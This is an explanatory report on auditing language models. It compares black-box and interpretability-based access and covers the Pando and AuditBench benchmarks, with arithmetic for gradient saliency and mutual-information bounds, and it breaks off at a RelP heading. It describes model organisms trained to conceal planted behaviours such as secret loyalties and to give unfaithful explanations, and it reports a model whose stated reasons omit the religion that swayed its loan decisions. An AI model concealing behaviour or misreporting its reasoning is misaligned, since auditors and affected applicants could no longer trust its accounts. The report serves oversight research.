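# When access to a model's internals helps an auditor

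## What an auditor can see, and the dispute over how much is needed

An audit of a language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text in reply, is a structured attempt to find out how the model behaves and why. The auditor may be a person or another AI system. Some auditors can only send the model inputs and read its replies. Others can also inspect the numbers inside it, using methods from interpretability, the field that studies how models compute their answers. Experiments have only partly supported the expectation that auditors with internal access learn more. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of access in a benchmark called *Pando* and found that internal access improved an auditor's predictions only when the interpretability tool isolated the features that determine the model's output.

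In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer, approving or rejecting synthetic applications and writing out its reasoning. Each application had two versions that conveyed different things about the applicant's religion. In one pair that differed by a single sentence, the model rejected one version and approved the other. It did not cite religion in either explanation. In both, it discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was identical, but it called the ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason.

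Suppose an auditor has a few dozen of these decisions, with the reasons, and must predict the next ones. If she takes the reasons at face value, she will build a rule around the debt ratio, and the rule will fail wherever the sentence about religion changes the decision. But the shift is only 3.7 points, so a rule that ignores religion might still get most decisions right, and she could miss the fact that a regulator would most want to know. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect without looking inside the model, but their method can test only those factors that somebody (in their case another language model) has proposed.

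### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor can see come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | Submit the same application with and without the sentence on religion |
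| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | See that the model gave "approve" a probability of 51% in one case and 98% in another |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Measure how strongly each word of the application pushes towards "approve" |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Check whether the training data held past loan decisions |

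The weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every application. Activations are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, so they change with the input. An auditor could compare the activations for the two versions of an application to see where they differ. A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed very slightly, such as how much the model's score for "approve" would change if its internal encoding of the word "Hindu" changed a little. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. An auditor might fine-tune a model on a few harmful requests to see whether an ability the developer had suppressed comes back.

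In this report, the transcript is the record of inputs and outputs that the auditor already has, including any reasoning the model wrote out, which is also output. A readout is what an interpretability tool reports about the model's internals on given inputs, such as a ranking of the words in an application by their influence on the decision.

Researchers draw the borders between the levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what training optimises, as white-box. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface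 but cannot copy its weights. Readers of an audit therefore can't rely on the label alone and have to check what the auditor was able to do.

The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators often have days when they need weeks, and cite two outside organisations that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

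### Models with a known answer, and how to score an audit

It is hard to check an auditor's account of Claude Sonnet 4, because nobody already knows the correct answer. Researchers therefore test auditors on a model organism, which is a model trained on purpose to have a known behaviour. The term comes from biology, and the speaker in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the practice to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it. *Model organisms of misalignment*, the post from researchers at Anthropic that made the case for the method, acknowledges a trade-off. Steering a model more strongly towards a fault makes the fault easier to produce and study, but its appearance then proves less about models that nobody steered. That ease is useful for testing auditors. If researchers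 have trained a loan model to favour one religion, they can check the auditor's answer against the bias they trained into it.

Three scores do most of the marking.

Held-out accuracy is the share of decisions that the auditor predicts correctly among those whose outcomes she has not seen. If she studies 10 loan decisions, predicts 90 others and gets 72 right, her held-out accuracy is 80%. If the model approves about half the applications, guessing would give her about 50%.

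F1 measures how well she names the things that matter. It combines precision (how much of what she named is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer she named), by the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the model decides on income, debt and religion, and an auditor names income, debt, age and postcode. Two of her four fields are right, so precision is 50%. She has found two of the three real fields, so recall is 67%, and F1 is 57%. Zhong and colleagues apply F1 to input fields in this way, and the resulting score is called field F1 from here on. It is easier to do well on than accuracy in one respect, because an auditor can name the right fields without knowing at what level of debt the model begins to refuse.

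AUROC applies to tools that give each candidate a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a readout scores two fields that affect the decision at 0.9 and 0.4, and three that don't at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The field that affects the decision scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The auditor still has to choose a cutoff score for deciding which fields to believe.

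### What the auditor wants to know

These scores suit different purposes, and arguments about access often go wrong because the people in them have different purposes in mind.

An auditor may want to predict what the model will do on new inputs, as the loan auditor above does. Held-out accuracy directly measures how well she can do this, and she doesn't need to understand the model. If religion correlates with some other detail of the application, a rule based on that detail may predict the model's decisions just as well as one based on religion.

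An auditor may also want to know what a model is concealing. Ordinary inputs can be almost useless for this, because the behaviour may appear only in particular circumstances, and direct questions may fail too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test this kind of audit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained further not to confess it. An AI agent investigates the model and submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. To succeed, the agent has to come up with the right hypothesis, which is a different task from predicting a list of yes-or-no answers.

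A rejected applicant, by contrast, wants to know why the model decided as it did. Casper and colleagues point out that people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation in some jurisdictions, including the European Union. The explanation has to give the actual reasons for that decision, not just plausible ones. This is also the hardest answer to check, because outside a model organism there may be no agreed account to compare it with.

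A readout that helps with one task can be little help with another. In Zhong and colleagues' prediction task, the gains came from gradient-based readouts. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched for concealed behaviour, their strongest white-box tools were one that describes activations in ordinary language and one that alters activations to make the model more likely to disclose the behaviour.

### The argument of 2024

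When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box, and they feared this would become the standard. They argue that an auditor cannot try every possible input, so she has to guess which ones matter, and her guesses tend to miss a backdoor (a behaviour that a rare trigger sets off) or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards). Her results then depend on which questions she asks, and a developer who knows those questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. She cannot rely on the model's own explanations either, because they often fail to match the process behind the decision. Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access does not let her study the model apart from the filters around it, and that a list of failures gives the developer little to do except train on those failures,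 which may not fix the cause.

They proposed giving auditors much more than the ability to read internals. Gradients let an auditor search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail. They noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on a model with public weights and reusing the result. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer thought it had removed. The evidence for both is fairly direct, because an auditor can test whether the attack works.

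Their case for interpretability was more tentative. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internals whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. This inference seems sound, provided the classifier is good enough. But if the classifier can detect the user's politics, the auditor learns only that the information is present, and it may have no effect on the answer. A capable model will presumably register a user's politics whenever the user states them, so the auditor should expect this uninformative result.

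On 15 February 2024, a practitioner whose company carries out black-box audits of algorithms replied to the five objections in a blog post, mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine*, and rejected them all. The post argues that auditors need not guess at inputs, because they can use the full historical record of how a system treated real people. Nor do they need to locate a fault, since audits "are supposed to decide whether something is going wrong". Finding the fault is the job of whoever repairs it, and an auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest. The post adds that a system's underlying reasoning does not matter if it consistently passes a good battery of tests, and that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

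Much of this reply is persuasive for the audits its author has in mind, where the harm is defined, the affected groups are known and the system has a history. A lender's records could reveal unequal treatment by religion if the lender had recorded religion. The reply is much weaker for an undeployed model, which has no record to examine, and for conduct that appears only under rare conditions. It also depends heavily on the word "consistently", since passing past tests is evidence about future cases only if those cases resemble the tests. And the post mostly denies that the question of why a model decided as it did belongs to auditing, rather than answering it.

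In October of the same year, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defended black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. They argued that querying the finished model can establish how it behaves, while access to the training data, the training procedure or the architecture without its weights cannot, because each of these is compatible with many different finished models. They liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. The crash test exposes few trade secrets, works on any make of car, and can cover situations that have not yet arisen, which historical records cannot. They did not think black-box access was always enough, since it does not reveal, for example, what the developers intended. They proposed that auditors first state their question as a statistical hypothesis and then ask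 for whatever further access the test requires.

This position is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues claimed, because a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. They disagree more sharply with mathbabe about what an audit is for.

The argument for deeper access has since extended to regulation. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, restated it and proposed ways to protect developers' secrets. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues, Casper among them, proposed three levels of access to define it, and wrote that the white-box level "likely enables the most accurate risk assessments".

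That "likely" takes the place of a measurement that none of the parties of 2024 had made. Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques, mathbabe argued from professional experience, and Cen and Alur reasoned about what different kinds of evidence can establish. Testing whether a readout improves an auditor's conclusions requires giving the same auditor the same transcript of a model whose behaviour is known, once with the readout and once without, and comparing the scores. Researchers took up such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. The difference between the two scores, called the uplift, is informative only if the auditor without the readout had a fair chance to learn what the model would reveal anyway.

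## Measuring what the transcript already reveals

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to answer questions as though the user were a woman and another as though the user were a man. Both models denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller model then acted as auditor and had to guess it. The question and the refusal gave the auditor no useful evidence, but its guesses improved when it also received words or concepts that interpretability tools had extracted from the model's activations. A prefill, which starts the model's answer for it (here with "My secret is:") and lets it continue, raised the auditor's success rate above 90%, higher than any of the white-box tools did. Since a prefill requires no access to the internals, the improvement from the tools did not show that the auditor needed such access. The prefill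 also worked on a model hiding an encoded instruction, though almost nothing worked on a third model that was hiding a single word.

Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for this error of crediting a white-box tool with what prompting alone would have revealed. The tool may work well, but the comparison is flawed because the auditor without it never had the chance to question the model properly. Model organisms make the error more likely, since many of them reveal their behaviour easily. Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary prompting revealed evidence of the planted behaviour in many of their models, even though the models rarely confessed to it.

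A weak baseline can make a tool look better than it is, even when the model isn't concealing anything. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines tools that feed one model's activations to a second model, which describes them in words. Earlier work had tested such tools on questions like which currency a country uses, and counted correct answers as successes. Li and colleagues gave the second model only the original text and the question, with no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64%, the same as the better of two tools and far above the other's 38%. With a Ministral model, it averaged 68%, against 61% and 27% for the tools. The activations may well have contained the answers, but this test cannot show that the tools read them, because the second model did at least as well without them.

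### How Pando sets up an audit

Zhong and colleagues wanted models whose decision rules they knew exactly and whose explanations they could make accurate, misleading or absent. They wrote three scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question: whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. Ten named fields describe each case. Five take one of two values, such as whether a car is new or used, and five are whole numbers, such as its price.

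For each model, the researchers drew a decision tree at random. In a decision tree, each question is about one field, and the answer determines the next question. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields and gives a verdict after d questions. At depth 1, the rule might be "yes if the car is used". At depth 4, the tree contains 15 questions and 16 possible endings, but each case goes through only four of the questions. The researchers chose cutoffs that split the cases fairly evenly, and kept the overall share of yes answers between 40% and 60%.

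They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100,000 example cases to follow the tree. They put the rule in the weights because a tool could have found it simply by reading the prompt if it had been written there. They phrased the training cases in about 1,000 different ways and audited each model on a phrasing it had not seen in training, so that the model could not rely on the wording. They retrained any model that failed to reach 95% accuracy. The full set has 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation.

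Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with a case from the safety-policy scenario. The table shows the ten fields, the conditions that decide the answer, and the conditions a misleading explanation would cite.

| Field | Value in this case | Condition in the true rule | Condition in the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | Low | |
| Logging | Off | Off | |
| Risk estimate | 90/100 | Above 70 | |
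| User authorisation | Unauthorised | | Unauthorised |
| Request complexity | 85/100 | | Above 80 |
| User trust score | 22/100 | | Below 50 |
| Deployment phase | Deployment | | |
| Tool access | Enabled | | |
| Conversation turns | 12 | | |
| Minutes since last request | 5 | | |

The tree's questions cover oversight, then logging, then risk, and lead to the answer "yes". Zhong and colleagues use this tree only as an illustration because its answers would not be balanced enough for the benchmark. What the model learned to write after "yes" depends on its training setup.

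In the faithful setup, the training answers give yes or no, followed by the true reasons: low oversight, logging off, and risk above 70. In the no-explanation setup, they give only yes or no. In the unfaithful setup, the model learns to give the correct answer with reasons from a second tree that shares no fields with the first.

An auditor with only this one answer could not refute the misleading explanation, because everything it cites is true of the case. The user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the trust score is low. She has a better chance with several answers. The verdict comes from one tree and the reasons from another, so the same reasons should sometimes accompany a yes and sometimes a no.

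The audit uses 100 fresh cases, which Zhong and colleagues balanced so that half the answers are yes. The auditor sees the model's answers to ten cases, drawn at random, and must predict the other 90. It consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten answers and writes a rule in plain English, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to each unseen case. The held-out accuracy scores these predictions, and the field F1 scores the fields the rule mentions.

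Every auditor in the main comparison sees the same ten cases and uses the same two models with the same basic instructions. GPT-5.1's instructions include a slot for extra evidence, which holds a readout computed on those cases when the auditor is white-box. The slot is empty for the transcript baseline, which Zhong and colleagues call sample-only.

### What asking for a reason adds

The ten answers reveal much less about deeper rules. In the no-explanation setup, the transcript baseline predicted 94.4% of answers correctly at depth 1, 83.9% at depth 2, 64.5% at depth 3 and 57.2% at depth 4. At depth 1, any readout could improve on the baseline by less than six percentage points. At depth 4, the tree has 16 endings, so ten answers cannot cover them all, and GPT-5.1 did no better than a simple program that copied the answer of the most similar known case (59.0%).

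The researchers then tried a prefill. For each of the ten cases they started the model's reply with the answer it had given and the word "because", and put what followed in the slot. These are the scores, averaged over all depths and scenarios:

| Training setup | Baseline accuracy | Prefill accuracy | Baseline field F1 | Prefill field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 80.5% |
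| No explanation | 75.0% | 76.4% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Unfaithful explanation | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% |

The baseline receives no explanation, so the small differences in its results between setups presumably reflect which trees the researchers happened to sample. The useful comparisons are within each row.

When the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, using a prefill to ask for its reasons raised accuracy by 8.8 points and field F1 by 20.4 points, more than any white-box readout added in that setup. An evaluation without the prefill would have reported a respectable gain for the best readouts, which a reader could have taken as a reason to examine the model's internals. This is the elicitation confounder, which the researchers could switch on and off in this setting.

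Nearly a fifth of the predictions were wrong even with a truthful explanation. One likely reason is that the prefill auditor receives only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each continuation, which would cut off an explanation with three or four conditions. Each explanation also covers only the conditions that applied to that case, so an auditor who reads a truthful "no, because oversight is high" doesn't learn what happens when oversight is low.

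In the no-explanation setup, the prefill gained 1.4 points on average. Almost all of this came from shallow trees, with gains of 2.6 points at depth 1, 3.2 at depth 2, and practically none at depths 3 and 4. Some continuations were empty. Yet *pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a post by one of Pando's authors, reports that asking these models for a reason sometimes yielded relevant information, although nobody had trained them to give one. Prompting may therefore still reveal something about a model trained without explanations.

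The unfaithful explanations misled the auditor only slightly. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points and field F1 by 8.0, and the auditor's rules mentioned the decoy fields at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 could check the explanations against the ten answers, which may have limited their effect.

Zhong and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals of about two points either side of each average accuracy, so the gain in the faithful setup is clear but the other two differences in accuracy are not. They calculated each interval separately, from scores that vary mostly because some trees are easy and others hard. Since every auditor faced the same trees, subtracting one auditor's scores from another's, model by model, would remove much of that variation. Anyone can do this with the individual predictions, which Zhong and colleagues have released.

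### An upper limit on the gain

Whether a readout can add anything to the transcript is partly a mathematical question, and Zhong and colleagues answer it in their Proposition 2.1. Let D be the transcript, V an explanation that the auditor has elicited, W the readout, X a new input and Y the model's yes-or-no answer to it. Write A(D, V) for the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could reach with D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) for the highest it could reach with the readout as well. Then

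0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the average amount by which the readout reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the transcript, the explanation and the new input. The model's weights may fully determine its answer, but the auditor is uncertain because many rules fit the same ten answers. The information is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

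The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the readout. For the right-hand one, suppose the auditor initially gives "yes" a probability of p. Her best guess is the likelier answer, which is correct with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The readout changes her probability to q, so her chance of being correct becomes ½ + |q − ½|. The improvement cannot exceed |q − p|, the distance the probability moved. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The average of this divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the right-hand inequality follows.

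If a readout carries 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. An ideal auditor could come very close to that. Suppose she is at 50% on every case after reading the transcript, and the readout moves her to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. She will then be right 60% of the time, a gain of ten points, from a readout that carries just over 0.02 nats.

The gain will often be smaller. Suppose the transcript has brought her to 75% for yes, and the readout moves her to 85% or 65% with equal chance. This readout carries more information, about 0.027 nats, and the limit is nearly 12 points. But she still guesses yes in both cases, so her accuracy does not change. The readout changes only how confident she should be, which held-out accuracy does not measure.

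The limit is most informative when the mutual information is zero. A readout that contains nothing about the answer beyond what the transcript, the explanation and the input already imply cannot help an ideal predictor. Above zero, the limit rules out little, since even 0.005 nats would allow an improvement of 5 points. Zhong and colleagues do not estimate the mutual information for any of their readouts.

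The experiment also differs in one respect from the proposition, which compares an auditor who has the transcript and an explanation with one who has the readout as well. In Pando, only the prefill auditor receives an explanation. The white-box auditors work from the transcript and the readout, so their scores measure what a readout adds to the answers alone. In the faithful setup, the prefill beat the readouts, but the experiment didn't test whether adding a readout would have improved on the prefill.

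### Real auditors are not ideal predictors

GPT-5.1 does not draw every conclusion that the transcript supports, as an ideal predictor would. Zhong and colleagues tested a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with any of the ten answers, and predicts each new case by a vote among the rest. The program, which uses no language model or readout, scored 76.3% in the faithful setup, 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% in the unfaithful setup. These scores are 2 to 3.5 points above GPT-5.1's with the same ten answers, and the score in the unfaithful setup nearly equalled that of the best white-box readout.

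The program had an unfair advantage, because its designers built in the fact that the rule was a tree of depth four or less. The result still shows that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the transcript. A readout that only pointed it to the fields that best fit the ten answers could raise its score, even though the mutual information in the proposition would be zero.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates usable information with the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In the classical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who cannot break the cipher can use none of it. Decrypting the messages creates usable information, although it adds no information in the classical sense. Such a readout may likewise create usable information for an auditor with limited powers of inference.

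Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) give a small mathematical example in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. A number O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the correct answer is more likely to be yes when O is −1 or 1 than when it is 0. A basic logistic predictor given only O can only make the probability of yes rise or fall steadily as O increases, so it does no better than giving the same probability every time. If it also receives O squared, it predicts as well as any predictor could. But O squared can be calculated from O, so it adds no information.

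Liang and colleagues found a less obvious source of error in their experiments on image classifiers. They tested whether signals from inside a classifier helped a small neural network predict when the classifier would be right. So that they would know the correct answer in advance, they generated artificial right-or-wrong labels from the classifier's stated confidence alone, which meant the internal signals could add nothing. The network still appeared to benefit from the internal signals in 308 of 600 comparisons. The researchers traced this to the rule for choosing which stage of training to keep, which left the baseline network poorly trained. When they changed the rule on a set of 120 comparisons, the false gains fell from 50 to none. In a separately written version of the network, random noise had produced false gains in 80 of 120 comparisons under the old rule.

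When researchers in an audit spend weeks adjusting a tool and its instructions but only an afternoon on the baseline, some of the measured uplift may come from the difference in effort.

The corrected comparison can also miss a real signal. When Liang and colleagues planted one of about 0.005 nats, the comparison detected it in none of 20 trials in either of two settings. By the arithmetic above, a signal of that size could raise an ideal predictor's accuracy by as much as 5 points. An auditor can just as easily miss useful information in a readout, particularly if it is buried in other output. Zhong and colleagues had to cut the output of one tool, which traces chains of influence through the model, to about 200,000 tokens so that GPT-5.1 could read it. Cywiński and colleagues worried that 200 descriptions of internal features would overwhelm their small auditor, so they had it work through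 them in stages. An uplift of zero is therefore weak evidence that the internals contain nothing useful, and better evidence that this auditor could not use this readout.

### What a shuffled readout would add

A placebo readout would separate the effect of a readout's content from the effect of simply having one. The auditor would receive the real transcript of one car-buying model with the readout from another that follows a different rule, in the same format and with the same instructions. Zhong and colleagues report no such test.

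In Pando, the auditors that receive gradient-based scores, the readouts that did improve predictions, are also told that fields with higher scores are more likely to belong to the rule. The transcript baseline gets no comparable hint. It is instructed to focus on which fields matter, so the hint probably contributes little, but measuring the hint's effect would require a control that keeps the hint and changes the scores.

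In the closest existing example, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of readout from the original model, which had not been trained to keep a secret. This readout helped only with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Otherwise it brought no improvement, and in some cases it made the results worse. This is good evidence that their tools had detected something specific to the secret-keeping models, even though a prefill revealed more.

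*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compared written explanations with a placebo. The task was to judge how large a prediction model's error would be. Some judgements came with a written explanation generated for that case, some with a placebo explanation generated for a different case, and some with no written explanation. Accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with none, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Average confidence was slightly higher with either explanation than with none. Without the placebo, a reader might have taken the three-point difference between the right explanation and none for a modest benefit.

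However, a shuffled readout may contradict the transcript and mislead the auditor, besides lacking information about the right model. A genuine readout could then beat the shuffled one without being useful. In the experiments where internal signals added nothing by design, Liang and colleagues still found apparent gains over randomly shuffled signals in 308 of 1,920 comparisons, and restricting the shuffle to cases with similar outputs barely helped. The genuine readout therefore has to beat the transcript alone as well as the shuffled readout.

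Shuffling would also fail to detect a readout that only restates the transcript, because a restatement of the wrong transcript would be useless too. A different control could give an auditor the tree-voting program's counts of how often each field appears in the surviving trees, presented as importance scores in the format of a gradient readout. These counts identify the fields in the rule better than GPT-5.1 does from the transcript (a field F1 of 68.0% against 61.6% in the no-explanation setup). Any improvement would come from better use of the ten answers, because the counts don't use the model's internals. Measuring how much more a real readout helps than these counts do would be a stricter test of the internals.

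I expect the gradient-based readouts to pass the shuffled test, because Zhong and colleagues found in a separate analysis that their scores are clearly higher for fields that belong to the rule.

### Setting a fair baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) worked out the basic design in *Conditional probing* for a simpler case, in which a small classifier tries to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a model's activations. Researchers used to compare a classifier that had only the activations with one that had only a baseline description of the word. But if the activations contained only the information missing from the baseline, the classifier that used them could still do worse. Hewitt and colleagues gave both classifiers the baseline but only one the activations, with zeros in their place for the other. For an audit, this means that both auditors keep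 the full transcript.

| What the auditor receives | What to compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and elicited explanation | Transcript | What asking for reasons adds |
| Transcript and readout | Transcript | What the readout adds to the answers |
| Transcript, explanation and readout | Transcript and explanation | What the readout adds once the auditor has also asked for reasons |
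| Transcript and another model's readout | Transcript | The effect of format, hints and extra text |

The queries should be the same for every auditor. If one auditor sees ten loan decisions in which religion happens to vary and another sees ten in which it does not, the difference in their scores is weak evidence about their tools. Real auditors choose their next question based on the last answer, and because Pando fixes the queries, it does not measure how well they would do that. Fixing the queries is still the right place to begin, because otherwise a tool can seem good only because the auditor using it chose good questions.

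The agent should also be the same, including its instructions and the effort put into tuning them. Zhong and colleagues tried 18 versions of their auditors and reported the best version of each type of readout in their main results. This makes the failures more convincing, but it slightly favours the readouts over a baseline that had only one version. Choosing the versions on one set of models and scoring them on another would remove this advantage.

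Equalising the resources each method uses is harder. *pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* criticises Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench for giving a black-box auditor a generous allowance of queries while a white-box tool supplied results from a fixed set of 50 prompts. The post accepts that this comparison may make sense in practice, where an auditor would use each tool in whatever way suits it, but the comparison cannot show which kind of access is more informative. Pando fixes the number of cases at ten, but the amount of computation still differs, since a prefill requires the model to write ten more short passages and a gradient requires extra computation on the weights. An audit should at least report the computation each method used alongside its scores.

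Auditors need to measure separately how much the model's explanations help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calculates a "simulatability gain", which is a predictor's accuracy with the model's explanation minus its accuracy without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also asks for a prediction first from the original question and answer, then with only the explanation added. A gain near zero means that this predictor could not use the explanation. A large gain raises the baseline that a readout of the model's internals must beat, so an auditor who plans to ask for explanations anyway should judge the readout by what it adds to the transcript and explanation together.

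## How the main readouts are computed

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings pass through a series of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B), and each layer adds its results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final token by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Pando's models answer yes when the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no", so the difference between the two, written Δ, decides the answer.

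Suppose a car-buying model computes Δ = 3a + 0b, leaving out a constant. Here a is 1 if the car is used and 0 if it is new, and b is 1 if it is black and 0 if it is white. For a used black car, the activations contain both facts, and a readout that describes them will list both. The gradient, or slope, of Δ is 3 for a and 0 for b. The list describes what Zhong and colleagues call "task representation", the information about what the input contains. The gradient describes what they call "decision computation", the processing that makes the answer depend on some fields and not others. A real model will usually represent a car's colour, like a user's politics, whether or not it uses it.

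| Readout | What the auditor reads | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | A score for each input field | Which fields would change the answer if the model's encoding of them changed slightly? |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | A score for each input field | The same question, with a calculation less prone to noise |
| Logit lens | Ranked words for each layer | Which word would the model give if it stopped at this layer? |
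| Residual-to-token similarity | Ranked words for each layer | Which words do the activations resemble? |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled features with strengths | Which learned patterns are present? |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of labelled features | Through which features did the input lead to this output? |
| Activation oracle | An answer to the auditor's own question | Do the activations contain information about a topic she names? |
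| Natural-language autoencoder | A short description | What information do the activations contain? |

### Gradient saliency

For each token t of a query, with embedding eₜ, Pando's gradient readout computes

sₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖₂.

An embedding has many entries, so the derivative is a list of slopes, one per entry. The norm ‖·‖₂ reduces this list to one number by taking the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The tool adds up the token scores in each field. The auditor receives the token scores and field totals for each of the ten queries, and each field's average.

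A norm is never negative, so the auditor learns that a car's condition matters but not whether being used counts for or against the car. She also doesn't learn the cutoff for a numerical field. She has to work out both the direction and the cutoff from the ten answers.

Adding up scores across tokens also favours fields that take more tokens to write. A price such as $37,259 probably takes several, and "white" only one. In Zhong and colleagues' car models, price averaged 45.6 when the rule ignored it and colour averaged 25.8 when the rule used it, so an auditor who picked the highest totals could choose the wrong field. Running the same calculation on the original Gemma would give her a usual score for each field to compare against, but the comparison would be rough because fine-tuning may change the scale of all the scores.

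### Where gradients fail

A loan model might compute its score as a × b, where a is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and b is 1 if she is employed. It approves only applicants with both. The gradient with respect to a is b, so it is zero for an unemployed applicant. That is correct for her, because adding or removing a guarantor would not change her result. But an auditor who concludes that the model ignores guarantors will be wrong about every employed applicant. If the applicant has neither a guarantor nor a job, both gradients are zero, so the readout does not show that the model uses either input.

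A hard threshold causes a worse error, because the gradient can be misleading even about the case being examined. If the rule is "yes when risk is above 70", the score is flat on both sides of 70. The slope at a risk of 90 is zero, yet lowering the risk to 60 would reverse the answer. Neural networks usually approximate such a step with a steep curve that flattens away from the threshold, an effect called saturation. For the curve 1/(1 + e^−(r − 70)), where r is the risk, the slope is 0.25 at 70, less than 0.007 at 75, and about two billionths at 90.

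Averaging the gradient over queries solves the problem for conditions that are common among the queries, but not for rare triggers, which are often what an auditor most wants to find. If five of ten loan applicants are employed, the gradient for the guarantor is 1 for those five and 0 for the rest, and the average of 0.5 shows that guarantors matter. If only one applicant in a hundred is employed, ten random queries will include no employed applicants about 90% of the time, and the average will then be zero.

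When the curve is steep, averaging helps only if some query falls near the cutoff. If risk is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of ten queries will lie within four points of the cutoff of 70. With a perfectly hard step, the slope is zero even close to the cutoff, so more queries would not help.

Pando takes the norm for each query before averaging, so that slopes with opposite signs don't cancel. For example, suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two features, a and b, is present, so that its score is a + b − 2ab. The slope for a is +1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1, so averaging the slopes over a balanced set of queries before taking the norm would give zero.

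*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) describes two established remedies for unreliable gradients. SmoothGrad averages the scores over slightly altered copies of the input. This reduces noise, but small alterations to a risk of 90 will not bring it near 70. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one. A path from a risk of 0 to a risk of 90 crosses the steep part of the curve, so the method recovers almost the whole change in the score. But it still gives the guarantor a score of zero if the baseline has neither a guarantor nor a job, because b stays at zero along the whole path, and so does the slope for a. Integrated Gradients also takes more computation, because it repeats the calculation at each step of the path (ten steps in the *RelP* experiments).

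### RelP

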